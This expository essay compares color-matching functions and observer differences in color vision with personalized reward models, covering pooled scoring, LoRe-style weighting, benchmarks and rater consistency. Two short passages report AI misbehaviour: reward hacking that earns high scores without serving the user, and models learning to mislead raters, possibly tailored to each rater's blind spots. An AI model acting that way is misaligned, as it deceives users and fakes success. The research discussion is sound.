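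Describing a particular person is harder than describing a population, because researchers have to estimate that person's eight numbers from a limited set of matches. Adding parameters can make the result worse, since the model may fit random variation in the person's matches. Li and Smet (2025), in *Validation Experiment for Individual Observer Color Matching Functions*, compared a modified version of Asano's model with a version that has fewer parameters. Nine observers rated the predictions, and for seven of them the simpler version was more accurate than both the full one and the CIE's 2015 average for ten-degree areas. With only nine people, this is modest evidence that personal functions are worth estimating, and it also suggests keeping them simple.

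### Standards for groups

An easier alternative is to sort people into groups and give each group its own table. As Long and Fairchild recount, Abhijit Sarkar and colleagues started with 47 of the observers from the 1959 experiments behind the 1964 standard. They added 61 sets of functions calculated from the 2006 model for ages 20 to 80. From these they chose five typical sensitivity curves for each type of cone, giving 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible observers. Seven of the 125 were enough to represent the 47 real people reasonably well. Later researchers refined the set to eight.

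People's disagreements about which lights match cause the problem, but a tester can also use them to find out which group someone belongs to. The tester shows the person pairs of lights that should match for one group but look different to the others, then assigns the person to the group whose pairs match best. Sarkar's team classified 30 people using matches of this kind and also built a device with narrow-band LEDs that could do the same for anyone.

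In 2020 Asano and Fairchild combined this approach with the eight-parameter model. They found that ten groups were enough for personalized imaging, but that predicting individual viewers' matches on a laser projector could take as many as 50. Two people whose small differences hardly show on an ordinary screen may see clearly different colors from a laser projector, so they can share a table for the screen but not for the projector. The right number of groups therefore depends on how people vary, which lights are used, and how large a mismatch matters. More groups also make it harder to assign people correctly, because neighboring groups predict nearly the same matches. Developers who group users in a personalized reward model face a similar choice about the number of groups.

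Film production is an obvious place to use such groups, because colorists, who adjust a film's colors, often compare different kinds of display. Two displays with the same X, Y and Z values on the 1931 standard may not match for some or even all of the people in the room. In *Using Categorical Observers to Minimize Metameric Failures on Wide Color Gamut Displays*, Meininger, Lynch and colleagues (2023) tested Asano and Fairchild's ten groups on two displays with very different spectra. They wanted to find out whether a real viewer has a best group, whose table reduces the mismatch between the displays. A 2024 journal version also discusses how studios could use the method.

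Even if every viewer matched their group perfectly, a problem would remain when people work together. If a colorist and a director belong to different groups, two displays calibrated to match for the colorist may look different to the director. They would have to choose one person's table, compromise, or use displays on which the difference is smaller.

### Changing the table or changing the light

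Long and Fairchild distinguish two problems that a single average can hide. In the first, everyone may see a large mismatch between two displays, but roughly the same one. In the second, each person may see only a small mismatch, but in a different direction, so that one person finds one display too pink and another finds the same display too green. A better shared table can fix the first problem but not the second.

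There is good evidence that the first problem is common. In *An Experiment to Evaluate Observer Metamerism on Displays* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the 1931 functions had the largest error of the CIE's tables, 11.1, while the 2006 functions for ten-degree areas had an error of 5.1. The newer average removed more than half of the error without being fitted to individuals. Individual functions also greatly improved on the 1931 standard in that experiment, but some of the gain probably came from replacing an old average rather than from fitting each person.

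Apple has taken the first route by calibrating its Studio Display XDR to a new set of functions, Apple CMF 2026, which it designed to make different displays look more consistent. MacRumors' *Studio Display XDR White Paper Reveals New Color System and Future Calibration* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to address limitations of the 1931 model. Anyone who measures the display now needs an instrument that supports the new functions, which shows why companies are slow to abandon a shared standard they know is flawed.

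Solving the second problem requires either different settings for different viewers or a light on which they disagree less. Korchagin and colleagues studied the light, using an instrument that mixes up to four narrow bands of laser light. Many combinations of bands can produce the same color for the standard observer. With 19 available wavelengths, there are 969 sets of three bands and 3,876 sets of four, although not every set can produce every color.

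The researchers calculated how five colors would look to the 151 people in Asano's data. When they chose the bands that allowed the finest adjustment, the colors people would see differed from the intended one by an average of 1.9 to 4.9 units, depending on the color. When they chose the bands to minimize disagreement, the average fell to 0.6 to 1.9 units, compared with 1.2 to 2.5 for a good LCD screen. Narrow bands therefore need not cause more disagreement than broad ones if they are chosen with many observers in mind. The researchers expect real differences to be larger than these figures, because their model leaves out some of the variation between people. Long and Fairchild had similarly found that a projector with seven carefully chosen primary lights could greatly reduce observer metamerism.

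Manufacturers can also measure how much observers disagree. *Multimedia systems and equipment* (2023), a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines an observer metamerism index for displays. Its example data contain individual functions for twelve age groups, from 22 to 77. A buyer could use such an index to compare how much viewers are likely to disagree about two displays, in addition to comparing the displays' accuracy for the standard observer.

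### Why a matching table does not identify pure green

Hardin's point that the standard observer predicts matches but not pure hues applies to all of these tables. BSI's *Colorimetry CIE standard colorimetric observers* describes the standard functions only as representative of the "colour-matching properties" of people with normal color vision. The limit follows from the mathematics. In the example above, we could replace Y with X + Y. For the standard observer, both lights would then have the values 4 and 8, so they would still match. For the second observer, one light would have the values 4 and 8 and the other 3 and 7, so they still wouldn't match. Any reversible conversion of this kind predicts the same matches, which is why the CIE was free to choose X, Y and Z for convenience.

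We can't determine from the matches which of these sets of numbers, if any, corresponds to the way colors look. In particular, we can't determine where blue and yellow balance, so the matches can't provide the common scale that Byrne and Hilbert's hue magnitudes needed.

For the same reason, using a table doesn't commit anyone to a theory of color. A reflectance physicalist can use it to sort surfaces into types, and an eliminativist can use it to predict which colorless surfaces will look alike. A relationalist can say that two lights share a color for one observer and not for another, and someone who thinks one of those observers is mistaken can use the same calculation.

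Like Maxwell and Twin Maxwell, Brit and Mitt could even have identical color-matching functions and still choose different greens. A display maker could then put them in the same group and give them the same picture, and every match would be correct for both.

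## How personalized reward models tie a score to a user

A common kind of personalized reward model weights the features of an answer differently for different users, much as color-matching functions weight wavelengths differently for different observers. Predicting what a user will prefer is harder, though, than predicting which lights will match for an observer.

### One score for everyone

The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that

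P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Since r doesn't depend on the rater, the same scores have to fit every rater.

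Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The best fit is the score gap at which the formula gives 60%, which is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The same gap would fit a very different population, in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A six times out of ten.

A system that maximizes r gives everyone A, so 40% of people always get the answer they like less. Training usually stops short of this, because developers also penalize the system for moving far from its original behavior. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly the system follows the reward. If A and B start out equally likely, the system gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, which matches the share of people who prefer A, and 98% of the time when β is 10.

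Keeping β low doesn't solve the problem, because the system still has no information about who is asking. If it gives A to a random 60% of people and B to the rest, only 52% get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everyone A would satisfy the 60% who prefer it.

With more than two answers, pooling can favor a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Suppose that, for the person who failed the driving test, 60% of raters rank a bare practice plan first, a mixed answer (the plan with a sympathetic opening) second and sympathy alone last. The other 40% rank the mixed answer first, sympathy alone second and the bare plan last. The bare plan wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other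 answers. The mixed answer wins 40% against the bare plan and 100% against sympathy alone, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score even though most raters prefer the bare plan.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers of prominent systems first reduce each comparison to a majority vote. In this example, the bare plan would come first because it wins both its comparisons. Either way, the developer has chosen how to settle the disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

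### Adding the user

A personalized reward model replaces r(answer) with r(answer, user) and uses the new scores in the same formula. The difference between the scores of A and B can then be positive for one user and negative for another, so nobody has to accept a compromise score.

Getting enough data from each user is difficult. A pooled model can learn from everyone's comparisons, but a new user may have made only a few, and *PerSPL* (2026) points out that users have to read two responses for every comparison. Personalized reward models therefore have to use information from other people, and the main designs do this differently.

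The oldest approach is to sort people into groups, for example by age or personality type, and train a separate reward model for each. This helps only if the groups differ in what they prefer. If 60% of younger raters and 60% of older raters prefer A, both models will learn the same reward gap of 0.41, and the minority in each group will be no better off. Nationality would similarly have been a poor predictor of which chip someone calls pure green. Each group also needs enough data to train its own model, which limits the number of groups.

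Another design gives each user a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes their preferences. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, one network turns a user's past choices into the vector, and another scores an answer using that vector. PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, represents each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. Nobody has to decide in advance which groups matter, but the networks must learn to summarize a person from their choices.

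In the third design, all users share a few component scores and differ only in how they weigh them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted this idea from recommendation systems, which predict how someone would rank thousands of items after comparing only a few. They started from an existing reward model that represents each prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers. They then learned a rule for turning those numbers into a few component scores, while also learning every training user's weights. A user's score for an answer is the weighted sum

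r(answer, user) = w₁c₁(answer) + w₂c₂(answer) + …

in which the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose there are two components, which we'll call practicality and sympathy. The practice plan A has component scores (2, 1), and the sympathetic answer B has (1, 3).

| User's weights | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | A, about 60% of the time |
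| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6 | B, about 80% of the time |

The first user's 60% now describes one person's uncertainty rather than a split between people. If w is a user's weight on practicality, A's score minus B's is 3w − 2, so the model predicts A for anyone whose weight is above two thirds.

The names "practicality" and "sympathy" are not part of the model. Training finds whatever components predict choices well, and different components can make the same predictions. If we replace the second component with the sum of both, A becomes (2, 3) and B becomes (1, 4), and the weights (0.6, 0.2) give the first user the same scores of 1.8 and 1.4. Similarly, the three numbers in a color-matching table can be replaced with other sets of three that predict the same matches. LoRe's limits on the weights rule out this substitution of components but allow some others.

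Those limits also prevent a model from representing a user who dislikes what a component rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) drops the restriction so that one rater can give negative weight to something another rater values.

### Estimating a new user's weights

To add a new user, LoRe keeps the components fixed and finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable. With two components, it only has to find one number, since the weights add up to 1. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a user's weights.

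A weight fitted to only a few comparisons can mislead, however. If a new user compares A with B and picks A, the best fit is w = 1, which describes someone who cares only about practicality. Suppose the user then compares two other answers, C and D, whose component scores differ by 2 and −1, and picks D. The gap between C and D is 3w − 1, so the model predicts D only when w is below one third, but it predicts A only when w is above two thirds. No weight predicts both choices, and the best fit, 0.5, gets both wrong. The user may have made a slip, or may care about something that neither component measures, such as brevity, but two choices aren't enough to tell.

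One remedy is to assume that a new user is average until evidence suggests otherwise. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, splits each user's weights into a shared part and an individual deviation, and penalizes large deviations. This reduces wild guesses, but people with unusual tastes get roughly the average person's model at first.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a method that starts with several recurring preference patterns from earlier users and updates its estimate of a new user's preferences after every choice. It always leaves some probability that the user is unlike anyone seen before. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also builds uncertainty into the weighted-sum design.

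Developers can also choose questions that reveal more about a user's weights. An answer with component scores (3, 2) beats A by 1 for every user, so asking someone to compare the two would reveal nothing about their weights. The method in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) picks the comparison that should reveal most about which earlier users the new user resembles. Testers choose pairs of lights in much the same way when they sort observers into groups.

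*PerSPL* instead generates extra training data. The model learns from a user's few comparisons, predicts how that user would judge a large pool of other answers, and then trains on those predictions. This can help it generalize to more kinds of answers, but the predictions contain no new evidence about the user, so an early mistake could spread.

Weights that fit a user's past choices may not fit the next situation. Someone may want short answers at work and long ones when planning a holiday. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing models mix users' lasting traits with the circumstances of their past choices. It tries to separate the two and then combine the lasting traits with the current situation.

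A system trained on a poor estimate will also tend to exploit the estimate's errors. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback can exaggerate their preferences and is especially prone to reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without giving the person what they want. For instance, if someone liked two jokes, the system might put jokes in every answer. The paper suggests combining the personal reward with a safety model that is the same for everyone. The safety model could block harmful answers but wouldn't prevent the overuse of jokes.

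### Tests on simulated and real users

Bose and colleagues measured how often LoRe correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred. The table gives the accuracy for new users, whose choices were not used to train the components. "Pooled" is a model trained on the same data that gives each answer one score for everyone.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
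|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated. Each user's preferences come from a weighted sum of the scores of ten existing reward models, which is the structure that LoRe assumes. The high accuracy shows that LoRe can recover this structure from few choices, but it doesn't show that real people's preferences have it. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), two other common benchmarks also construct their users' preferences, using different dimensions of quality.

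The people in the other two datasets are real. In Reddit TLDR, 40 workers compared summaries, and 20 of them served as new users. PRISM covers conversations between AI models and participants from 75 countries, and the test included 643 new users. LoRe improved on the pooled model by only 2.4 percentage points on Reddit TLDR but by 10 on PRISM, even though it had far fewer choices per person there. It still mispredicted roughly three in ten choices on PRISM, and raters' own inconsistency may account for some of those errors.

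VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model for new users in both datasets. On PRISM, PAL's accuracy was 70.8% for users it had trained on, nearly as high as LoRe's, but only 59.0% for new users. A developer who tested PAL only on existing users would have greatly overestimated its accuracy for new ones.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits, or none. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025). In that study, non-personalized models often did as well as personalized ones or better.

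### Predicting from a person's history

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question has criteria describing what a particular user wanted. An AI model wrote one answer that met the criteria and another written to avoid them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind between 4.8 and 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

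The researchers wanted the two answers to be equally good in every other respect, but average helpfulness ratings were 4.9 to 5.0 for the first kind and 4.3 to 4.6 for the second. A reward model could therefore sometimes pick the right answer by scoring general quality.

The best existing model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached an accuracy of at most 75.94% in any of the three subjects. Ma and colleagues gave it no information about the user in this test, so the figure measures how well it can predict a user's preferences from general judgments of quality. When they gave the same model the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding out a user's preferences rather than applying them.

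Most reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions, because they had never learned to use them. Ma and colleagues got better results by training a separate model to read those questions and write out the user's likely criteria, which they then gave to the reward model. This usually restored the lost accuracy and often made the reward model more accurate than it was without any history.

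They also trained several personalized models on other data. With the smaller of two underlying language models, a pooled model that saw no user history was right 69% to 71% of the time, and none of the personalized methods beat it in any subject. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt methods designed to learn from several choices. But new users often have little usable history, so the case is realistic.

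A description of the user may not help much either. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), an AI judge had to choose the best of 64 candidate texts for each user of a review site. Given a description of the user's persona, it achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement, and a judge without the description did no worse. But a model trained to rank texts using a profile of the user's content matched the best method that learned from the user's own comparisons. A profile seems to help more when the model has learned to use it.

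A reward model that is better at choosing between two given answers may also not be better at helping to produce good ones. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on their benchmark came second in both uses. The benchmark's ranking of the six models correlated only weakly with their rankings in the two uses, at 0.26 and 0.37, though two earlier benchmarks did worse. These correlations are rough because they come from only six models, but a developer shouldn't choose a reward model by its accuracy alone.

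### When differences between users help

Personalization helps more when users' preferences vary more, although those users are also harder to predict. In the PersonalLLM tests, Bose and colleagues also simulated users with much more similar preferences. For new users, the pooled model's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.1% and LoRe's rose from 93.3% to 96.1%, so LoRe's advantage shrank from about 7 points to 3.

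Differences between users also help a model learn the components. Suppose every training user gave equal weight to practicality and sympathy. Their choices would depend only on the sum of the two scores, so nobody could use those choices to tell an answer with scores (2, 1) from one with (1, 2). The model would then have no separate practicality score to weight more heavily for a new user who cared mostly about practicality.

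Kang proves a related result for a fixed set of users whose choices follow the weighted-sum model. The result concerns regret, which is how much worse the recommended answer is for the user than their best one. If users differ in every respect that could change which answer is best for someone, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates stays bounded, however long it runs. Otherwise, for a broad class of learners, the worst-case total grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions.

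The proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum amount, which is doubtful when two answers are nearly equal. In Kang's simulations with ten users, regret leveled off as predicted. But those users met the diversity condition, so the simulations don't show how badly a model does when users are too similar.

For a developer, the result suggests recruiting training raters who differ in what they value, rather than just more raters, because a model can't learn how to serve a user who hates sympathy from raters who all like it, however many there are.

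### Components that people can interpret

A user can't check or correct their weights without knowing what the components measure. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tried to make such components easier to understand. Their model has several scoring components, and a router sets each one's weight according to the prompt. They rewarded the router for using few components on each prompt but all of them across prompts, and penalized components for making similar judgments.

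They first trained five components on questions from four areas, such as cooking and fiction, without giving the model each question's area. For each component, they looked at the 50 questions where the router gave it the most weight. On average, about 85% of these came from a single area, compared with 61% in an ordinary model of the same type. Overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

In a larger test, they adapted a model with 20 components to new preferences, using 50 examples for each and changing only the router. Accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.1%, compared with 9.57 points for the ordinary model. But these preferences were attributes such as humor and scientific rigor, not the mixed tastes of individual people. On the simulated users of PersonalLLM, the gain was only 2.47 points, although the ordinary model got slightly worse.

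The components are also easier to interpret as kinds of question than as values. One responds to requests to solve a competitive mathematics problem, and another to requests for advice. They could show a user where the model scores responses differently for that user than for other people, but not necessarily what preferences it has inferred.

### Learning without knowing who chose what

LoRe requires data on which choices came from the same person, at least during training. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D. If the data include rater identities, a developer can see whether the same people chose A and C. Without identities, the developer can't tell whether one group holds both preferences or the two are unrelated.

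In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) found a partial way around this in simulated driving and robot tasks. They represented each recorded behavior as a list of numbers and subtracted the rejected behavior from the preferred one. They looked for the main directions in which these differences varied across the crowd. A new user's choices determine the weight of each direction, so the crowd's data can remain anonymous.

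In a task where a robot arm reaches for one of four targets, this method predicted new choices with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a version that used users' identities and 54.7% for a single pooled reward. Identities mattered more in harder tasks, such as a simulated kitchen where each user cared about one of four chores. Accuracy there was 78.4% with identities and 72.2% without them.

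The gap was far larger when the robot had to act. After training on the personalized rewards, it completed the user's preferred chore 66.1% of the time when the method used identities and 4.6% when it didn't. A reward model that correctly predicts nearly three-quarters of choices can therefore be almost useless for training. Real people who want several things in different proportions may be harder to serve than these simulated users, who each wanted one thing.

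### Shared answers and current products

Some answers have to be the same for everyone, such as a rule for moderating an online community. Freedman proposes using personalized reward models for these cases too. The developer selects a jury of models, each model ranks the candidate answers as its rater would, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman has demonstrated this only with simulated raters. The choice of jury and the choice of voting rule can each change the outcome, but these choices are easier to inspect than the compromises inside a pooled score.

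The best-known forms of personalization in existing products work through text. In 2023, OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT, which let users say how they want it to respond. In 2024, it added a memory feature, which carries over information from earlier conversations. A chatbot can use such text without a separate reward model for each user. Users can't tell from these features whether a company also personalizes the rewards it uses in training.

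Asking people what they want avoids some of the difficulty of inferring it from their choices. If a user writes "give me the plan and skip the sympathy", no one needs to estimate a weight from ten comparisons. The near-perfect results in *Personalized RewardBench* when the model knew the user's criteria suggest this can work well. But people don't always know what they want until they see it, and few would think to list five criteria before asking a question.

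## Which disagreements between raters resemble disagreement about unique green

A personalized reward model can learn that one rater prefers the practice plan and another prefers the sympathetic answer. It could learn just as well that a third rater always gets tax deadlines wrong. Accurately predicting raters' choices therefore doesn't show whether the raters are right. A developer who wants to know whether separate scores measure quality has to examine the disagreement between raters.

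### What each theory would have a trainer fit

Suppose Ana and Ben have both failed a driving test for the third time. We ask each of them whether they would rather receive the practice plan or the sympathetic answer, so that neither has to guess what "better" means. Ana picks the plan and Ben picks the sympathetic answer.

A trainer who thinks of quality as Byrne and Hilbert think of color would fit one true score for each answer. On this view, Ana and Ben measure that score imperfectly, and at most one of them has ranked this pair correctly. The trainer would estimate how reliable each rater is, ideally from questions with known answers, and give the reliable ones more weight. If Ana and Ben are equally reliable, the trainer may never find out which one is right.

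The usual pooled reward model seems to be an attempt to do this, but its scores don't behave like measurements. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies of an answer can change a pooled model's scores, whereas the height of a hill doesn't depend on how many other hills are on the map. In the earlier example with three answers, the mixed answer beat the bare plan because it won an average of 70% of its comparisons (40% against the bare plan and 100% against sympathy alone), while the bare plan won 60%. If we add three near-copies of the mixed answer, each of which raters prefer to the original half the time, the bare plan still wins 60%, but the mixed answer's average falls to 58% (40%, 100% and three times 50%, divided by five). The bare plan now comes first, although no rater's preferences have changed.

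A dispositionalist trainer would fit the responses of normal raters in normal conditions. The trainer would choose a population, such as adults who have taken a driving test, exclude anyone who is tired or rushed, and predict what the rest prefer. If most of them choose the plan, then on this view the plan is better and Ben is mistaken, even though his judgment isn't impaired. As with color, the trainer has to decide who counts as normal, and a different decision could reverse the result.

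An eliminativist trainer would deny that either answer is better as such and would choose a standard to suit some purpose. A driving school might decide that its chatbot should start with a plan and include at most one sentence of sympathy. Raters would then check answers against this rule, and could make mistakes. If Ben dislikes the results, the school has a reason to reconsider the rule, but no evidence that the answers broke it.

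A relationalist trainer would fit a separate score for each rater because, on this view, the plan is better for Ana, the sympathetic answer is better for Ben, and neither is mistaken.

Trainers can adopt any of these targets without believing the theory behind it. A company may fit a score for each user because people come back when they like the answers. Similarly, a display maker can use the standard observer without thinking that average eyes see the true colors. But if the company claims that its scores measure how good an answer is for each user, it needs a reason to think that Ana and Ben disagree the way Brit and Mitt do.

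### Five conditions

Brit and Mitt's disagreement about the chip is a persuasive case for relationalism because it meets five conditions:

- Both are competent, since each has passed the standard tests.
- Each gives roughly the same judgment on another day.
- They look at the same chip in the same light and mean the same thing by "pure green".
- No independent test settles which of them is right.
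- Nothing else favors one of them, such as a better record on similar questions.

When a condition fails, the disagreement usually has a simpler explanation. A rater who can't read the language of the answers has probably misjudged them. A rater who chooses differently every time may have no preference that a separate score could represent. If two raters saw the answers in different circumstances, we may only need to make the score depend on the circumstances.

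A disagreement that meets all five conditions doesn't prove relationalism, since Byrne and Hilbert could still hold that at most one person is right. But a trainer can't fit a reward model to a fact that nobody can find out.

### How steadily raters repeat themselves

Most preference data can't show whether raters meet the second condition, because each rater judges a pair only once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single anonymous choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from other causes of a split vote. The table shows three populations that would all split 50–50 between answers A and B.

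| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater asked twice disagrees | Would say "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Separate scores would help only in the second population. A trainer can identify that population by asking the same people again, and the third by letting people say "neither". In the researchers' model, subtracting the second column from the first measures the lasting part of the disagreement. Vision scientists reasoned similarly when they compared how much one person's choices of pure green varied between two sessions with how much the choices varied between people.

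Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. If many people would say "neither", the trainer should ask for more information or leave the pair out. Otherwise, the trainer should personalize when lasting disagreement is high and pool the votes when it is low. If a pair's true values lie at least 0.1 from the cutoffs, the formula requires about 15,300 repeated judgments and 61,300 single ones to guarantee a 95% chance of classifying the pair correctly. These are worst-case figures, and the rule worked in simulations with 512 single judgments and at most 64 repeats per question. Even so, a developer could realistically collect that many only for a sample of questions of each type.

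*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence about how often users repeat their choices. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. After three days, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, but 58.6% (17 of 29), which is hard to distinguish from chance, when they had called it slightly better.

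Someone who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time will choose the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If all these users were like that, even a model that had learned everyone's favorites could predict at most 80% of their individual choices. Ten people are too few to rely on the exact number, but it suggests that personalized models could not learn to predict some of the choices they get wrong.

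People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated score fell within one point of the first, even though the answers appeared in the opposite order the second time. This result is not strictly comparable with the one for preferences, since a one-point shift on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

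The largest retest concerns survey questions rather than AI answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analyzed responses from 2,057 people who answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. Of the variance in these differences, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise.

They also divided the stable part in two, which is useful for thinking about reward models. Some people gave higher answers than others to most items, which accounted for 6.4 percentage points. The other 54.8 points came from people's reactions to particular items. If Ana rates every answer one point higher than Ben does, they still rank the answers in the same order, so only differences over particular answers can make them choose differently.

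In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), users rated AI messages written with different personalities. Stable differences between users accounted for 54% to 82% of the variance in nearly every rating, but only 23% for empathy. These figures don't show that people want different tones, because the result would be the same if some users liked every message and others disliked every message. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gives better evidence of individual patterns, in ratings of emotional scenarios. When the researchers split each rater's scenarios into two halves, the rater's departures from the consensus in one half correlated at 0.659 with those in the other.

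Inconsistent raters shift average ratings as well as adding noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, average harm ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also point out that a retest can miss a misunderstanding. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same judgment every time. Other raters may be consistent only under one wording, as when people choose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

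Raters can disagree consistently about a question that isn't a matter of taste. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) examines raters who judged how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows. Their disagreements came partly from each rater's stable tendencies, not only from sentences that everyone found hard. Some of those raters may have been repeating the same mistake. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that every lasting disagreement is a legitimate difference in values. But their rule would treat a rater's consistent mistake about a tax deadline as something to personalize, so a trainer should first ask whether the answer can be checked independently.

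### Length, facts, code and offense

Disagreements over length and tone come closest to the color case. Ana likes three sentences and Ben likes three paragraphs. Both can read well, and if they are only saying what they enjoy reading, no test could show that one of them has the length wrong. But if both want to pass a driving exam, we can test which kind of answer helps learners pass, and Ben may do better with the answers he enjoys less. His approval is then fallible evidence of how well an answer serves him.

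The retest figures also suggest that many style preferences are weak, and what a person wants can depend on the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that drew on personal information about the user with answers that did not. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with personal information slightly less often, 38.7% of the time against 41.9%. When the researchers told the AI to use personal information whenever possible, the gap widened to 34.6% against 49.3%.

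Factual accuracy fails the fourth condition, because we can check the facts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", but it contained factual errors, and the praise didn't make it accurate even for that participant.

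Wu also cites earlier research which found that language models can learn to mislead people through training on human feedback. If a rater prefers a misleading answer, a later check can show that the rater chose the wrong answer. Personalization could make models more misleading, because a model that learned each rater's preferences would also learn which mistakes that rater tends to miss.

The swaps are weaker evidence that people have no real preferences. Participants saw only one answer on the explanation page and had little reason to suspect a trick. Many may have forgotten the details or trusted the page. Even so, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations described the answer the participant had chosen.

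Whether code works is even easier to test, since we can run it. Suppose a script runs on Ana's computer but crashes on Ben's, which has an older version of some software. Ana prefers this script, Ben prefers another, and both are right. Whether a script works can therefore depend on the user, but only because users have different computers. Ben could believe that the script works on his machine and be wrong, just as Brandy could eat a poisonous plant and think it harmless. So a score can depend on the user even though the user's approval doesn't make the answer good. Disagreements about whether working code is pleasant to read are more like those about length.

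Judgments of offensiveness meet some of the conditions. Raters often disagree persistently, and no instrument detects offensiveness. But one rater may know that a phrase is a coded insult while another has never heard it, which is a reason to trust the first. Raters may also differ in how they react to the same words. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found that the number of hateful words in Reddit comments affected older raters' judgments more than younger ones'. If the question is how a comment affects its readers, each rater can reliably report their own reaction but not anyone else's.

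Harm to a third party doesn't depend on the rater's response. Suppose Ben asks for a joke about a coworker and likes the result. His approval may settle whether the joke amuses him, but not whether it hurts the coworker. If that harm depends on anyone's response, it depends on the coworker's. Other harms don't depend on a response at all. If the joke reveals the coworker's home address, the coworker is at risk even if nobody minds.

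Most answers raise several of these questions at once, so a developer could score each question separately. *Personalized RewardBench* shows that this is feasible. Its raters scored the preferred answers between 4.94 and 4.99 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the others between 4.55 and 4.72, a small difference compared with the gap of more than three points on the user's own criteria. A reward model could use one accuracy score for everyone and a separate score for how well the answer suits each user.

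### Groups and individual histories

Evidence from the last two years suggests that demographic groups are usually a poor basis for group-level scores, which a developer might prefer because individual data are scarce. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people, who judged qualities such as the politeness, offensiveness or safety of texts. The model predicted ratings somewhat better when it was given a rater's age, gender, race and education, and much better when it was given the rater's identity. For new raters, the demographic information gave almost no benefit. It had mainly helped with raters who had a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them.

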